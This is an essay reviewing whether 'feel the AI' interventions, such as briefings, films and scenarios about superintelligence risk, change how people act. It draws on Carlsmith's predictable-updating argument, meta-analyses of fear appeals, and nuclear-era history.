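# "Feel the AI" interventions: does conveying the scale and gravity of superintelligence change how people and institutions act?

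## What does "feel the AI" mean, and what is it meant to change?

A "feel the AI" intervention is a deliberate attempt to make other people grasp very advanced artificial intelligence as a real and near danger. It may be a talk, a film, a private briefing, a live demonstration or a role-play. Most people who design these interventions suspect that ministers, executives and even AI researchers will agree, if asked, that building machines far cleverer than people could end very badly, but then carry on as before. They also suspect that these decision makers would act more sensibly if they took in what they had agreed to. But feeling more, believing more, acting differently and acting more sensibly are four separate results, and an intervention can produce one without the others.

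Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so two people who both expect AGI next year may expect quite different things. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it in its mission statement, quoted by TIME, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to the essay *AGI Hype*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly uses a different test, based on profits. In *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose (2025) defines it as a system that can do almost every cognitive task a human can.

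Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Fighting to keep humanity in control*, by the campaign group ControlAI, sets a higher threshold, describing systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". People who expect superintelligence soon after AGI usually reason that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up the development of their successors. Superintelligence is harder to picture than AGI because most people have worked with a very capable colleague and can imagine a thousand of them, but nobody has met anything far more capable than all of humanity.

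Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. In the second case, people might live on, perhaps comfortably, but could no longer change how things are run. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Feel the ASI*, an unsigned and undated campaign page, puts the statement near its top, beside the result of a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave an average probability of 15% that advanced AI leads to extremely bad outcomes for humanity. People can easily accept a figure like that and still find it quite hard to feel how serious it is.

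### From a chant to a warning

The phrase started among people building the technology and looking forward to it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, liked to tell colleagues to "feel the AGI", and he led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported the chant in The Atlantic in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The programmer Simon Willison wrote a short note on their article, *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, in which he said the article strongly supported the theory that the firing grew out of a quarrel over product releases versus safety research.

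There was some dread in the slogan even then. The Atlantic's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman* reports that Sutskever had spent most of his time making AI more capable, but by the summer of 2023 was giving half of it to safety. He also told his team that OpenAI would build a bunker before it released AGI. His reasoning, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, was that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology and the scientists who had made it would need protection. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* notes that two other people who were present confirmed the remark. Sutskever had a felt understanding of what he was building. When he left in May 2024, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial",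 and he went on to found his own company to build superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent systems with him, resigned the same week and drew a gloomier conclusion: "We are getting long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI" (Fortune, 2024).

Leike's complaint is close to what the phrase came to mean outside the company. In the spring of 2025, Roose used his New York Times column, which also ran under the headline *Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I.*, to warn that hardly anyone was ready. A month later, Aza Raskin and Randy Fernando opened the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *AGI Beyond the Buzz* (2025) by asking what it means to "feel the AGI". Their answer focused on governance, accountability and society's readiness, and they treated quarrels over dates and definitions as a distraction. *Feel the ASI*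 expresses a related idea. The wider label "feel the AI" is a loose name for an idea that several camps arrived at separately, and no person or group has a settled claim to it.

The older meaning is still in use, and the journalist Max Read thinks it spoils the newer one. In a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *Q&A* (2025), he says that AGI has no accepted, measurable definition and that talk of its imminent arrival helps AI companies raise money. Journalists can grant that AI is powerful, he says, "just don't say, Are you feeling the AGI?" His point about money applies whether or not the technology develops as its makers predict. A campaigner who wants an audience to feel how enormous AI will be is making, at least at first, the same pitch as a company looking for investors.

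### What the audience gets

The most useful way to distinguish the methods is by what they present to people, because each leaves the audience a different part of the work to do.

- An argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is one, and so is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Readers have to turn the reasoning into a picture for themselves.
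- A story. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, tells the near future as a sequence of events. The picture comes ready-made, and readers have to judge how likely it is.
- A personal briefing, in which a speaker sits down with one official and answers questions. By its own count ControlAI has briefed more than 100 lawmakers on extinction risk. Much hangs on whether the official trusts the visitor.
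- A demonstration, where a real system does something alarming on a screen in the room. What it does will be small next to the danger at issue, and the viewer has to make the leap.
- A simulated experience, such as a tabletop exercise, a structured role-play in which participants take decisions for governments or companies as a crisis unfolds. They have to carry what they learned back to their actual jobs.
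- A real event. An AI incident short of catastrophe that shows people a danger they had doubted is known as a warning shot. Nobody arranges it, so strictly speaking it is not an intervention, but it is the obvious thing to compare the others with, and campaigners build on it when it comes.

Campaigns mix these. Despite its title, *Feel the ASI* consists mainly of arguments to read or watch, including one long scenario, followed by suggested actions. Visitors can sign an open letter in two minutes or write to a representative in five, and the most demanding suggestion is to change careers.

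### From exposure to sensible action

For any of these methods to work as its makers hope, six things have to happen in order: exposure, felt understanding, changed belief, belief that lasts, action, and sensible action. This order is a simplification, because people sometimes believe first and feel later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written about his own gut feelings lagging behind his beliefs. People also act without feeling anything, for example because their party told them to. But the theory is about this route, so it helps to follow one person through it.

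Suppose researchers offer to show a legislator on a technology committee an AI agent that breaks into a test computer with no human help. The first thing that can go wrong is that a vote runs late and she sends an aide in her place.

A policymaker who comes to watch the break-in may be impressed but unmoved, and she has perhaps sat through a dozen product demonstrations that looked much the same. Konrad Seifert, in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, thinks this reaction is normal. An acquaintance had urged him to tell diplomats that humanity could be over in two or three years without an international agreement. Seifert replies that this plan treats policymakers as if they were all alike, that pressing a varied group this way backfires, and that campaigners would do better to make themselves useful. If he is right, many interventions impress policymakers without moving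 them, and more forceful ones make matters worse.

Or the demonstration does frighten her, but about something else. She has just seen a computer broken into, so she reasonably worries about hackers, and her view of superintelligence doesn't change. The same thing happens to insiders. KFGO, an American radio station, reported that an OpenAI engineer had written "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". The word "finally" suggests that the engineer knew about the threat before feeling it. But the post alluded to widespread job loss, which is a serious worry but a different one from extinction.

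If a legislator does change her mind about superintelligence, the change has to last beyond the week. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat told Kokotajlo in an interview that *AI 2027* had given him about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts about the future". Then he had tariffs and a new pope to write about, and children who wanted things, and he set it aside. Douthat returned to the subject when he interviewed Kokotajlo, but a legislator with nothing more on AI in her diary until the spring may not.

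People who stay convinced still need a way to act. Our legislator may be in opposition, have no bill to vote for, or doubt that any one country's law would matter. Psychologists would say that she lacks efficacy, the belief that a protective action works and that she can take it. She can always speak publicly. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, collects statements by politicians, including one who reports that "very, very knowledgeable people" fear losing control of AI. That is a striking public statement from an elected official, but it reports other people's fear, and the page itself says that a lot more progress is needed. ControlAI counts more than 60 UK parliamentarians as supporters and one bill written and presented to the prime minister's office, which is more concrete action but still far from a law.

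Finally, she may act energetically but do the wrong thing. She might conclude that her own country must be the first to have anything this powerful, and vote for whatever would achieve that soonest.

The theory has five steps between exposure and sensible action. If seven in ten people made it through each step, about 17% of the original audience would reach the end; if half did, about 3% would. These rates are invented, and real ones would differ from step to step. Reaching 17% can still be a success in a legislature, where a handful of determined members can move a bill. But most evidence concerns the first two or three steps, and strong results there are compatible with almost nobody taking sensible action.

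### What counts as sensible

People who want decision makers to "feel the AI" disagree about what those decision makers should then do. ControlAI wants a halt. It says the world must "prevent superintelligent AI from being created by anyone, anywhere", and compares this with how other technologies that threaten civilisation are handled. Raskin and Fernando want better governance and different incentives for companies, which is regulation in a broad sense. Roose's headline suggests preparing for something that is coming anyway.

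Others want to win. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes Aschenbrenner's expectation that AGI will provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage", and a reader who believes that is unlikely to think first of slowing down. Governments can also want to win without talking about superintelligence. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes American policy in March 2026 as a bid for "dominance" through rapid development and export, with some regulation where the public was most annoyed. Understanding the stakes might therefore lead to caution or to a race, and measuring only how seriously people take AI would not distinguish between them.

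Even sympathetic observers have noticed the gap. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* discusses Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House who had been trying to persuade journalists and policymakers that transformative AI was probably close. It notes that lots of people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, then asks, "But what does that mean?" *AGI Hype* describes the difficulty for people who want a halt. They believe that AGI is near, that it could kill everyone and that people should therefore stop building it, and they have to get an audience to take the call to stop as seriously as the claim that AGI is near.

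No experiment can settle which of these responses is sensible, because that depends on how dangerous the technology is and what rivals would do. But a study can record which way people moved and how far. It can also look at measures that several camps would accept. For example, someone who wants a halt and someone who wants to win both have reason to want early warning when a system becomes dangerous.

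### How to read the evidence

The best evidence of a message's effect comes from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to see either the message or something else, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the message caused any difference between the groups that is larger than chance would explain.

Researchers often express that difference in standard deviations (SD), dividing the gap between the two group averages by the spread of individual answers. Suppose people rate their worry about AI from 1 to 7, the comparison group averages 4.3, the group that saw a film averages 4.6, and the spread is 1.5. The effect is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 SD, which researchers usually call small; 0.5 is medium. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD means that the average viewer ends up more worried than 58% of the people who did not see the film, compared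 with 50% if the film had no effect. At 0.5 SD the figure is 69%. By the usual standards, a study needs nearly 400 people in each group for a good (80%) chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, so the organisers of a workshop for thirty officials would probably not detect a real effect of that size.

Organisers of workshops and briefings mostly rely on before-and-after surveys, which put the same questions to the same people twice. These surveys are cheap but provide much weaker evidence than randomised experiments. Something in the news may have changed everyone's answers that week, and participants chose to come, so their responses may not be typical. Participants who have just spent a day with hosts who are plainly worried about AI can also guess which answer would please them, and may give it (the demand effect). Randomisation does not remove the demand effect, because people shown a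 frightening film can guess too. Asking again a month later in a survey that seems unrelated helps, as does measuring something that requires participants to give up time or money.

Campaign totals are weaker still as evidence that a campaign changed people, even when they count real actions. ControlAI reports more than 150 million views of its content, 140,000 signatures on its open statement and 50,000 messages sent to lawmakers with its tools, or roughly one signature per thousand views and one message per three thousand. But one person can account for several views, some signatories never saw the content, and many who signed may have been worried for years. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of them the campaign changed.

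## Why would feeling a danger change conduct when believing in it does not?

Joe Carlsmith's gut feelings about AI lagged behind his beliefs. He worked out what was wrong with this in his 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk", published soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.

When Carlsmith first heard in 2013 that AI might destroy humanity, he laughed and asked whether it would be like the film I, Robot. He later found the argument strong enough to take seriously and went to work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. But he still couldn't picture the danger. Nuclear war made him think of charred cities, while AI made him think of tiny robots, which he was bad at imagining. Late one night in the institute's kitchen, he asked someone passing through how to imagine an AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives".

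He noticed a pattern in himself. He accepts a forecast, for instance that AI systems will improve quickly, but his gut feeling doesn't change and he still expects roughly normal life. Then a new system appears, about as good as he had forecast, and he feels alarmed although nothing surprising has happened.

One of Carlsmith's examples is the idea that we might be living in a computer simulation. A friend told him that many kinds of intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he agreed. A few months later, researchers put 25 AI characters into a small simulated world, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith looked at a picture of the simulation, he felt more inclined to believe that he was in one himself. Yet if asked a year earlier, he would have said he was very likely to see such a thing.

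He calls the missing element realisation, which he distinguishes from belief. Everyone knows that they will die, but some people change how they live when a doctor shows them a scan of a disease that may kill them.

### What consistency requires

Carlsmith thinks this pattern is usually a mistake because probability theory requires the probability a person assigns today to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, each weighted by how likely they are to hold it.

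The rule permits some predictable changes of mind. Suppose I am 99% sure who won an election and am about to open the newspaper. I can be 99% sure that my confidence will rise to 100%. But there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, so the average is still 99%.

An official who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% can't consistently be 90% sure that she will say 20% once she has used the next model. Even if her estimate would drop to zero in every other case, her average would be 0.9 × 20% = 18%. To keep the 5%, she can allow at most a 1 in 4 chance of ever reaching 20%, because 0.25 × 20% = 5%. By the same reasoning, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that their probability will grow tenfold, or more than a 1 in 2 chance that it will double.

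In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, which was then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But from a distance the frightening version doesn't feel very frightening, so she guesses that she will say 20% where she will actually say 50%, and arrives at 18%. In principle this could cost her money. Because she expects to put doom at 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart, she would agree to sell, in that case only, a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if doom comes. When GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, she thinks the ticket is worth $50 but has to sell it for $30.

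He had made the same mistake in a 2021 report, where he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that anyone would have built the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These figures imply a risk of just under 8% if such systems exist (5 / 65). He then asked himself whether he would feel 92% safe facing machines that outdid people in science, strategy and persuasion. He expected to be much more scared than that, and soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate.

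Someone with consistent beliefs can still grow somewhat more worried over time. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, gave the example of a boat on a river. The passengers think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall ahead, and 10% likely that a waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile on will say so. They will probably see no such sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but only slightly dangerous is in a similar position. She should expect to grow a little more worried as AGI gets closer, but she should not expect her estimate of the risk to jump to 50%.

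### Could the gut be right?

An official who stays calm after a briefing might have good reasons that she can't put into words. Long arguments often go wrong somewhere, people have wrongly predicted the end of the world before, and the person briefing her wants something from her. Carlsmith accepts much of this. For years he treated his own lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be weak, and he still warns that people who tell others to ignore their gut feelings may be bypassing "important defenses".

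The rule about averages can show that two estimates are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. People with a phobia of flying know they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they would be foolish to raise their estimate today. The rule applies only to people who trust their later judgement more than their present one. Carlsmith mostly does, because his future self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call.

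I think the official's reaction to a powerful new model is a partial test of why she is calm, though. If she has considered the case for danger and thinks it is wrong, a model she fully expected should leave her about as calm as before. If she stops being calm the first time she uses it, her calm probably never came from judging the argument. If she stays calm, her calm deserves more respect, although she may just have got used to the model. Carlsmith notes that machines that sounded terrifying in advance can seem harmless when they arrive, because people meet them in their ordinary lives, with the same apartment and the same back pain.

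The test works less well for films and role-plays than for new models, because a new model is evidence about what AI can do and a film usually isn't. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, base their argument on this distinction, calling a cause of worry intrinsic if it brings new evidence about the threat and extrinsic if it doesn't. Their main example of an extrinsic cause is Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, which they suspect makes people worry about superintelligence more than is warranted. But they allow that an extrinsic cause can do good. If people worry too little about climate change, for example, a film with appealing actors could bring their worry closer to the right level without teaching them anything.

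When a film or an exercise frightens someone, she may be realising something she already had good grounds to believe, or she may be reacting to good acting. Her fear feels the same either way, so to tell which it is, we have to ask how strong the argument for the danger was beforehand.

Agar and Vilaça also worry that the extra fear will displace other concerns. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that all of a person's concerns draw on a finite pool of worry. If superintelligence takes a larger share, then climate change, which is less dramatic on film, gets a smaller one. This is a philosophical argument, and they don't test whether the pool is fixed. They also decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't show that its present share is too large. And the passage they quote from Weber is about attention, which is more plausibly fixed than worry,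 since a minister can't attend two briefings at once but may be able to worry about two things as easily as one.

### Feelings, numbers and experience

The theory has respectable psychology behind it. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposed that the emotions people feel while deciding influence their choices separately from their judgements of how likely and how desirable each outcome is. The standard account, which the paper argued against, explains risky choices by those judgements alone. People's emotions often diverge from their considered judgement of a risk, and when that happens, people often act on the emotions. A dictionary entry on *risk as feelings* gives the example of severe anxiety about air travel, which can lead people to make choices they wouldn't defend on calm reflection.

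If that is right, a person who believes in a danger without fearing it may well do nothing, and making her afraid may change what she does. But feelings can also make decisions worse, as the fear of flying does. Loewenstein and colleagues' hypothesis supports the view that people will act differently once they feel something, but not that they will act more sensibly. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) separates instinctive reactions to danger from risk as analysis, the use of logic and evidence to manage it. An official deciding what to do about superintelligence presumably needs both.

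Feelings are particularly insensitive to size. In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds were dying each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People may have answered simply to show that they liked birds, so the study doesn't prove that nobody can feel the difference between the numbers. But Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, describes a similar effect with human victims, which he calls psychic numbing. One person in trouble moves us, and we feel very little extra as the number of victims rises.

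Superintelligence is an extreme case for anyone prone to numbing. Campaigners often lead with the number of people at risk, which is everyone alive and perhaps everyone who might live later. Few people can feel that eight billion deaths are eight times worse than one billion. Differences in probability are also hard to feel. The AI researchers' average estimate of 15% would probably feel much the same to a reader if it were 5%.

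How people learn about a risk also affects how much weight they give it. "Decisions from experience and the effect of rare events in risky choice" (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) compared two ways of presenting the same gambles. Some participants read a description of the possible payoffs and their probabilities. Others pressed two buttons on a screen, as often as they liked, to see what each paid out before making a choice that counted. Participants who read the descriptions chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, while those who tried the buttons chose as if rare outcomes were less likely.

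Much of the second result comes from luck in small samples. If a button produces a heavy loss one time in ten, someone who presses it ten times has a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of never seeing the loss. She would reasonably conclude that the button is safe.

Everyone's experience of AI so far is a sample of this kind, because people have used AI many times and humanity has survived each time. Nobody can experience extinction and then adjust, so on this view people will keep finding their experience reassuring. Designers of simulations hope to supply the missing experience, and the As-If Machine experiments, discussed in a later section, test whether this works.

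But the study also gives a reason to doubt the theory. Officials mostly learn about superintelligence from descriptions, and the people who read descriptions gave rare events too much weight. Taken alone, the finding predicts that a minister who reads a report on extinction risk will be too frightened. The theory holds only if her years of uneventful experience outweigh the report, which is plausible, but Hertwig and colleagues didn't test that combination. A role-play also isn't much like pressing the buttons, because its designers make sure that the crisis happens every time. Participants learn what a disaster might be like but not how often to expect one.

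### Does frightening people change what they do?

Health researchers have tested this question for decades, using fear appeals about topics such as smoking, cancer and HIV. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest pooled analysis, covers 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message, and the other saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The frightening messages moved people an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.22 to 0.35. The average person who saw a frightening message was further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

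This effect is real but fairly small. It combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so it doesn't measure conduct alone. The participants averaged 23 years old, and well over half of the samples consisted of university students.

Only 71 of the samples included a measure of fear. In those, the messages raised fear by 1.00 SD but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30 SD. An AI workshop may likewise frighten its audience much more than it changes what they think or do.

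Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared different kinds of message. Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm had no reliable effect on behaviour; the interval ran from -0.08 to 0.42, so the true effect could be zero. For messages that stressed both the severity and the reader's own risk, the interval ran from 0.24 to 0.63. This is some of the best support for the theory, because most of these interventions try to make the danger feel close to the audience's own lives. A talk that dwells on the size of the catastrophe without persuading listeners that it could happen to them is likely to change their behaviour less.

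Making a moderately frightening message more frightening seems to do little. In the 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the strongest messages did no better than the moderate ones (a difference of -0.05 SD), though the interval, from -0.34 to 0.24, allows for a modest effect either way. Messages recommending a one-time action worked about twice as well as those recommending a lasting habit (0.43 against 0.21).

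### Fear with nothing to do about it

The best-known explanation of why fear appeals sometimes fail is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges whether the threat is serious and applies to her. If not, she stops listening. If so, she becomes afraid and asks whether she can do anything effective about it. She tries to control the danger if she thinks she can. Otherwise she controls her fear, by changing the subject, deciding that the speaker is exaggerating or not thinking about it.

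A 2010 experiment by Smerecnik and Ruiter shows the difference with two HIV messages. One told readers that using a condom could prevent infection, and the other that infection was possible even with a condom. Raising the threat strengthened the intention to protect themselves by 0.76 SD among people who read the first message, but weakened it by 0.19 SD among those who read the second. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern matches what Witte's model predicts.

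Researchers disagree about how general the pattern is. In a stricter 2013 analysis, *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured actual behaviour. In the six that qualified, raising either one changed behaviour only when the other was high, by 0.31 SD for threat and 0.71 SD for efficacy. The researchers concluded that flawed methods probably explained the inconsistent results in other studies.

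Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed many more studies and found more favorable results. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 SD when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 SD when they didn't. They found no type of message, recommended action or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. Kok and others disagreed in 2018, arguing that frightening people can backfire and is ethically doubtful, especially when the audience can't do much about the threat.

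The two sides disagree partly because they count different evidence. A sceptic who counts only experiments that measure behaviour and vary both fear and efficacy has half a dozen studies, too few for firm conclusions. Tannenbaum and colleagues have far more data, but much of it concerns attitudes and intentions, and they compare messages with and without efficacy statements mostly across different studies, which may differ in other ways. Both sides agree that frightening people works better when there is something useful for them to do, but they disagree about whether fear without efficacy has half the effect or none.

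Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguished two kinds of efficacy: response efficacy (the action works) and self-efficacy (one is able to take it). Their analysis excluded attitudes and covered 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, many of them from studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues had also used (Albarracín worked on both analyses). The overall effect was 0.31 SD. Messages stating that the action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that didn't mention it. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). Only one study in their collection had varied the two kinds of efficacy separately, so I would treat the contrast between them as tentative.

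Bigsby and Albarracín also sorted the messages by topic. Messages about cancer had an effect of 0.55, and those about the environment or society had 0.06, the lowest of the ten topics. The 0.06 comes from only 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues, who included attitudes, had found 0.24 for a similar category. One plausible explanation is that a person can make herself safer by getting screened for cancer but can't fix the environment. Superintelligence is like the environment in this respect.

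### From intention to behaviour

Even people who sincerely intend to act often don't. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, reviewed 47 randomised experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 SD and behaviour by 0.36 SD, so behaviour changed a bit more than half as much as intentions did.

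Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, review this and two later analyses. One covered 11 experiments on physical activity, in which intentions changed by 0.45 but behaviour by only 0.15. The other covered 25 experiments on exercise and diet, in which the changes were 0.64 and 0.41. So the change in behaviour was between a third and two thirds as large as the change in intentions, depending on the collection. Some of the change in behaviour may not have come through intentions. Webb and Sheeran also analysed 15 experiments that did not appreciably change intentions, and behaviour still changed by 0.20.

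As a rough illustration, suppose a frightening briefing raises officials' intention to act by 0.3 SD. If just over half of that effect carries over into what they do, their behaviour would change by only about 0.16 SD.

Conner and Norman identify several things that widen the gap between intention and behaviour, and most of them apply to politicians. Intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is hard, when it conflicts with other goals, and when the intention is unstable. In one study, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 for people whose intentions wavered.

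In the same review, people's feelings about an action were a better predictor of whether they changed their behaviour than their judgement of how useful the action was. This does not directly support the theory, because the feelings were about the action, such as whether going for a run is pleasant, and not about the danger that the action would avert. An official may be terrified of superintelligence but find it even more unpleasant to tell her party leader that she wants to talk about human extinction.

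### What could anyone do about superintelligence?

Carlsmith ends his essay with the scene from *Schindler's List* in which Schindler breaks down because he kept a car he could have sold to save ten more people. A reader replied that Schindler had a concrete way to help, since he could use money to rescue people. Most people who come to feel the danger of superintelligence have no similarly concrete way to reduce it.

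Campaigners have made it easy for an ordinary citizen to sign an open letter, and fear appeals work best for one-off acts like this. But she may doubt that signing will make any difference, and Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that this matters more than any doubt about whether she can do it. Campaigners can't honestly remove that doubt. A doctor can tell a patient that a vaccine works, but nobody can say with the same confidence that a signature, or even a law, would prevent a superintelligence that several countries are able to build.

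Decision makers have more power, which is a good reason to aim interventions at them. A minister can introduce a bill and a chief executive can delay a product. But either may believe that stopping alone won't work because it would only hand the lead to a rival. Their sense of efficacy then depends on what they expect others to do. Frightening ten leaders one at a time may therefore achieve less than a single meeting at which each learns that the other nine would also like to slow down. As far as I know, nobody has compared the two.

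Witte's model implies that an official who was never afraid will look much the same as one who was afraid but found nothing to do about it. Both will be polite and change the subject. An organiser who concludes that the message was too weak will be inclined to make the next one more frightening. That is the wrong remedy for the second official, and Tannenbaum and colleagues' evidence suggests it wouldn't help much with the first one either if the original message was already moderately scary.

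A speaker would do better to offer an official smaller actions whose results she could see. For example, a rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents would give a government earlier warning, and the speaker can truthfully say so without claiming that it would prevent extinction. The risk is that the official passes the rule, feels better and decides that nothing more is needed.

The head of a leading AI company can race to build superintelligence first and may well believe that doing so would work, so racing meets both conditions for efficacy.

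## Did fear of nuclear war make governments more careful?

Scientists, doctors and film-makers have been trying to frighten governments about nuclear weapons since 1945. Some reached a president, and historians can read his diary entry from the same day. Fear of nuclear war seems to have made governments much more careful about using their weapons than about building more.

### The atomic scientists' campaign

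In January 1946 Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on enriching uranium for the first bombs, told readers of *Collier's* magazine that he was frightened and was writing to frighten them. Two months later Urey, Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists contributed to *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback that sold about 100,000 copies. In its most vivid chapter the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described a similar bomb exploding over Manhattan. Einstein and Leo Szilard then founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to raise money for more such warnings to the public.

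The scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, and by March 1946 an American government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had worked out how it might operate. The committee thought that inspection alone would fail, because a plant making fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs, and inspectors might learn too late which it was making. It proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country caught with its own plant would clearly be in violation, and the others would have about a year's warning before it had a bomb.

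Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added two conditions in June 1946. Violators would face punishment that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans should destroy their bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. It did not want foreigners running its uranium industry while its rival had the only bombs, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build his own. In July, while the talks were under way, the United States exploded two more bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan at the end of the year, and the Security Council never adopted it.

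More fear would probably not have saved the plan for international control of atomic energy. The American and Soviet governments both took the bomb extremely seriously, but each wanted the other to disarm or open up first. The scientists had more success within the United States, where they could lobby people with the power to do what they asked. In 1946 they helped defeat a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead.

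The historian Paul Boyer, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), argued that the scientists' campaign helped the people it opposed. The scientists had told Americans that the bomb was horrifying and that only international control could protect them. After the Baruch Plan failed, Americans were still horrified but had lost hope of that protection, and an enemy would soon have the bomb too. Politicians who wanted a larger arsenal could offer it as protection to a public that the scientists had already frightened.

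Surveys fit this argument fairly well. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reports that in the early 1950s the average American thought another world war about as likely as not. Yet 68% believed that the military would protect the country completely from an atomic attack, or at least prevent heavy damage. These people were worried and trusted their own armed forces. But the surveys can't show that the scientists' warnings caused that trust. The communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and the first Soviet atomic test all came between 1948 and 1949, and any of them would have strengthened the case for rearming even without Urey's warnings.

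By 1947 Lilienthal, who had helped design the plan for international control, had lost patience with efforts to frighten people. As chairman of the new civilian commission, he complained that "scaring the daylights out of everyone" would get the country nowhere (quoted in Overpeck, 2012, *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*).

Truman seems to have felt the gravity of the bomb. The day after Nagasaki was destroyed, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. Truman kept control of the decision for the rest of his presidency and never used the bomb again, even when the war in Korea went badly. He also expanded the arsenal from a handful of bombs to several hundred and approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

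The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a similar result. Coming so close to war badly frightened John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, and within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than two decades, from a few thousand warheads to about 40,000.

### What The Day After did to its audience

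On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which a war in Germany escalates until nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City. The survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, are left to die of radiation sickness. The director, Nicholas Meyer, had told journalists he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". About 100 million people watched. According to Overpeck, the film was on in 46% of American homes with a television, and in 62% of the homes watching anything at that hour.

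Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would stop making and deploying new weapons, organised viewing parties and vigils. Conservatives feared that the film would panic the public into supporting disarmament. Psychiatrists set up hotlines for distraught viewers.

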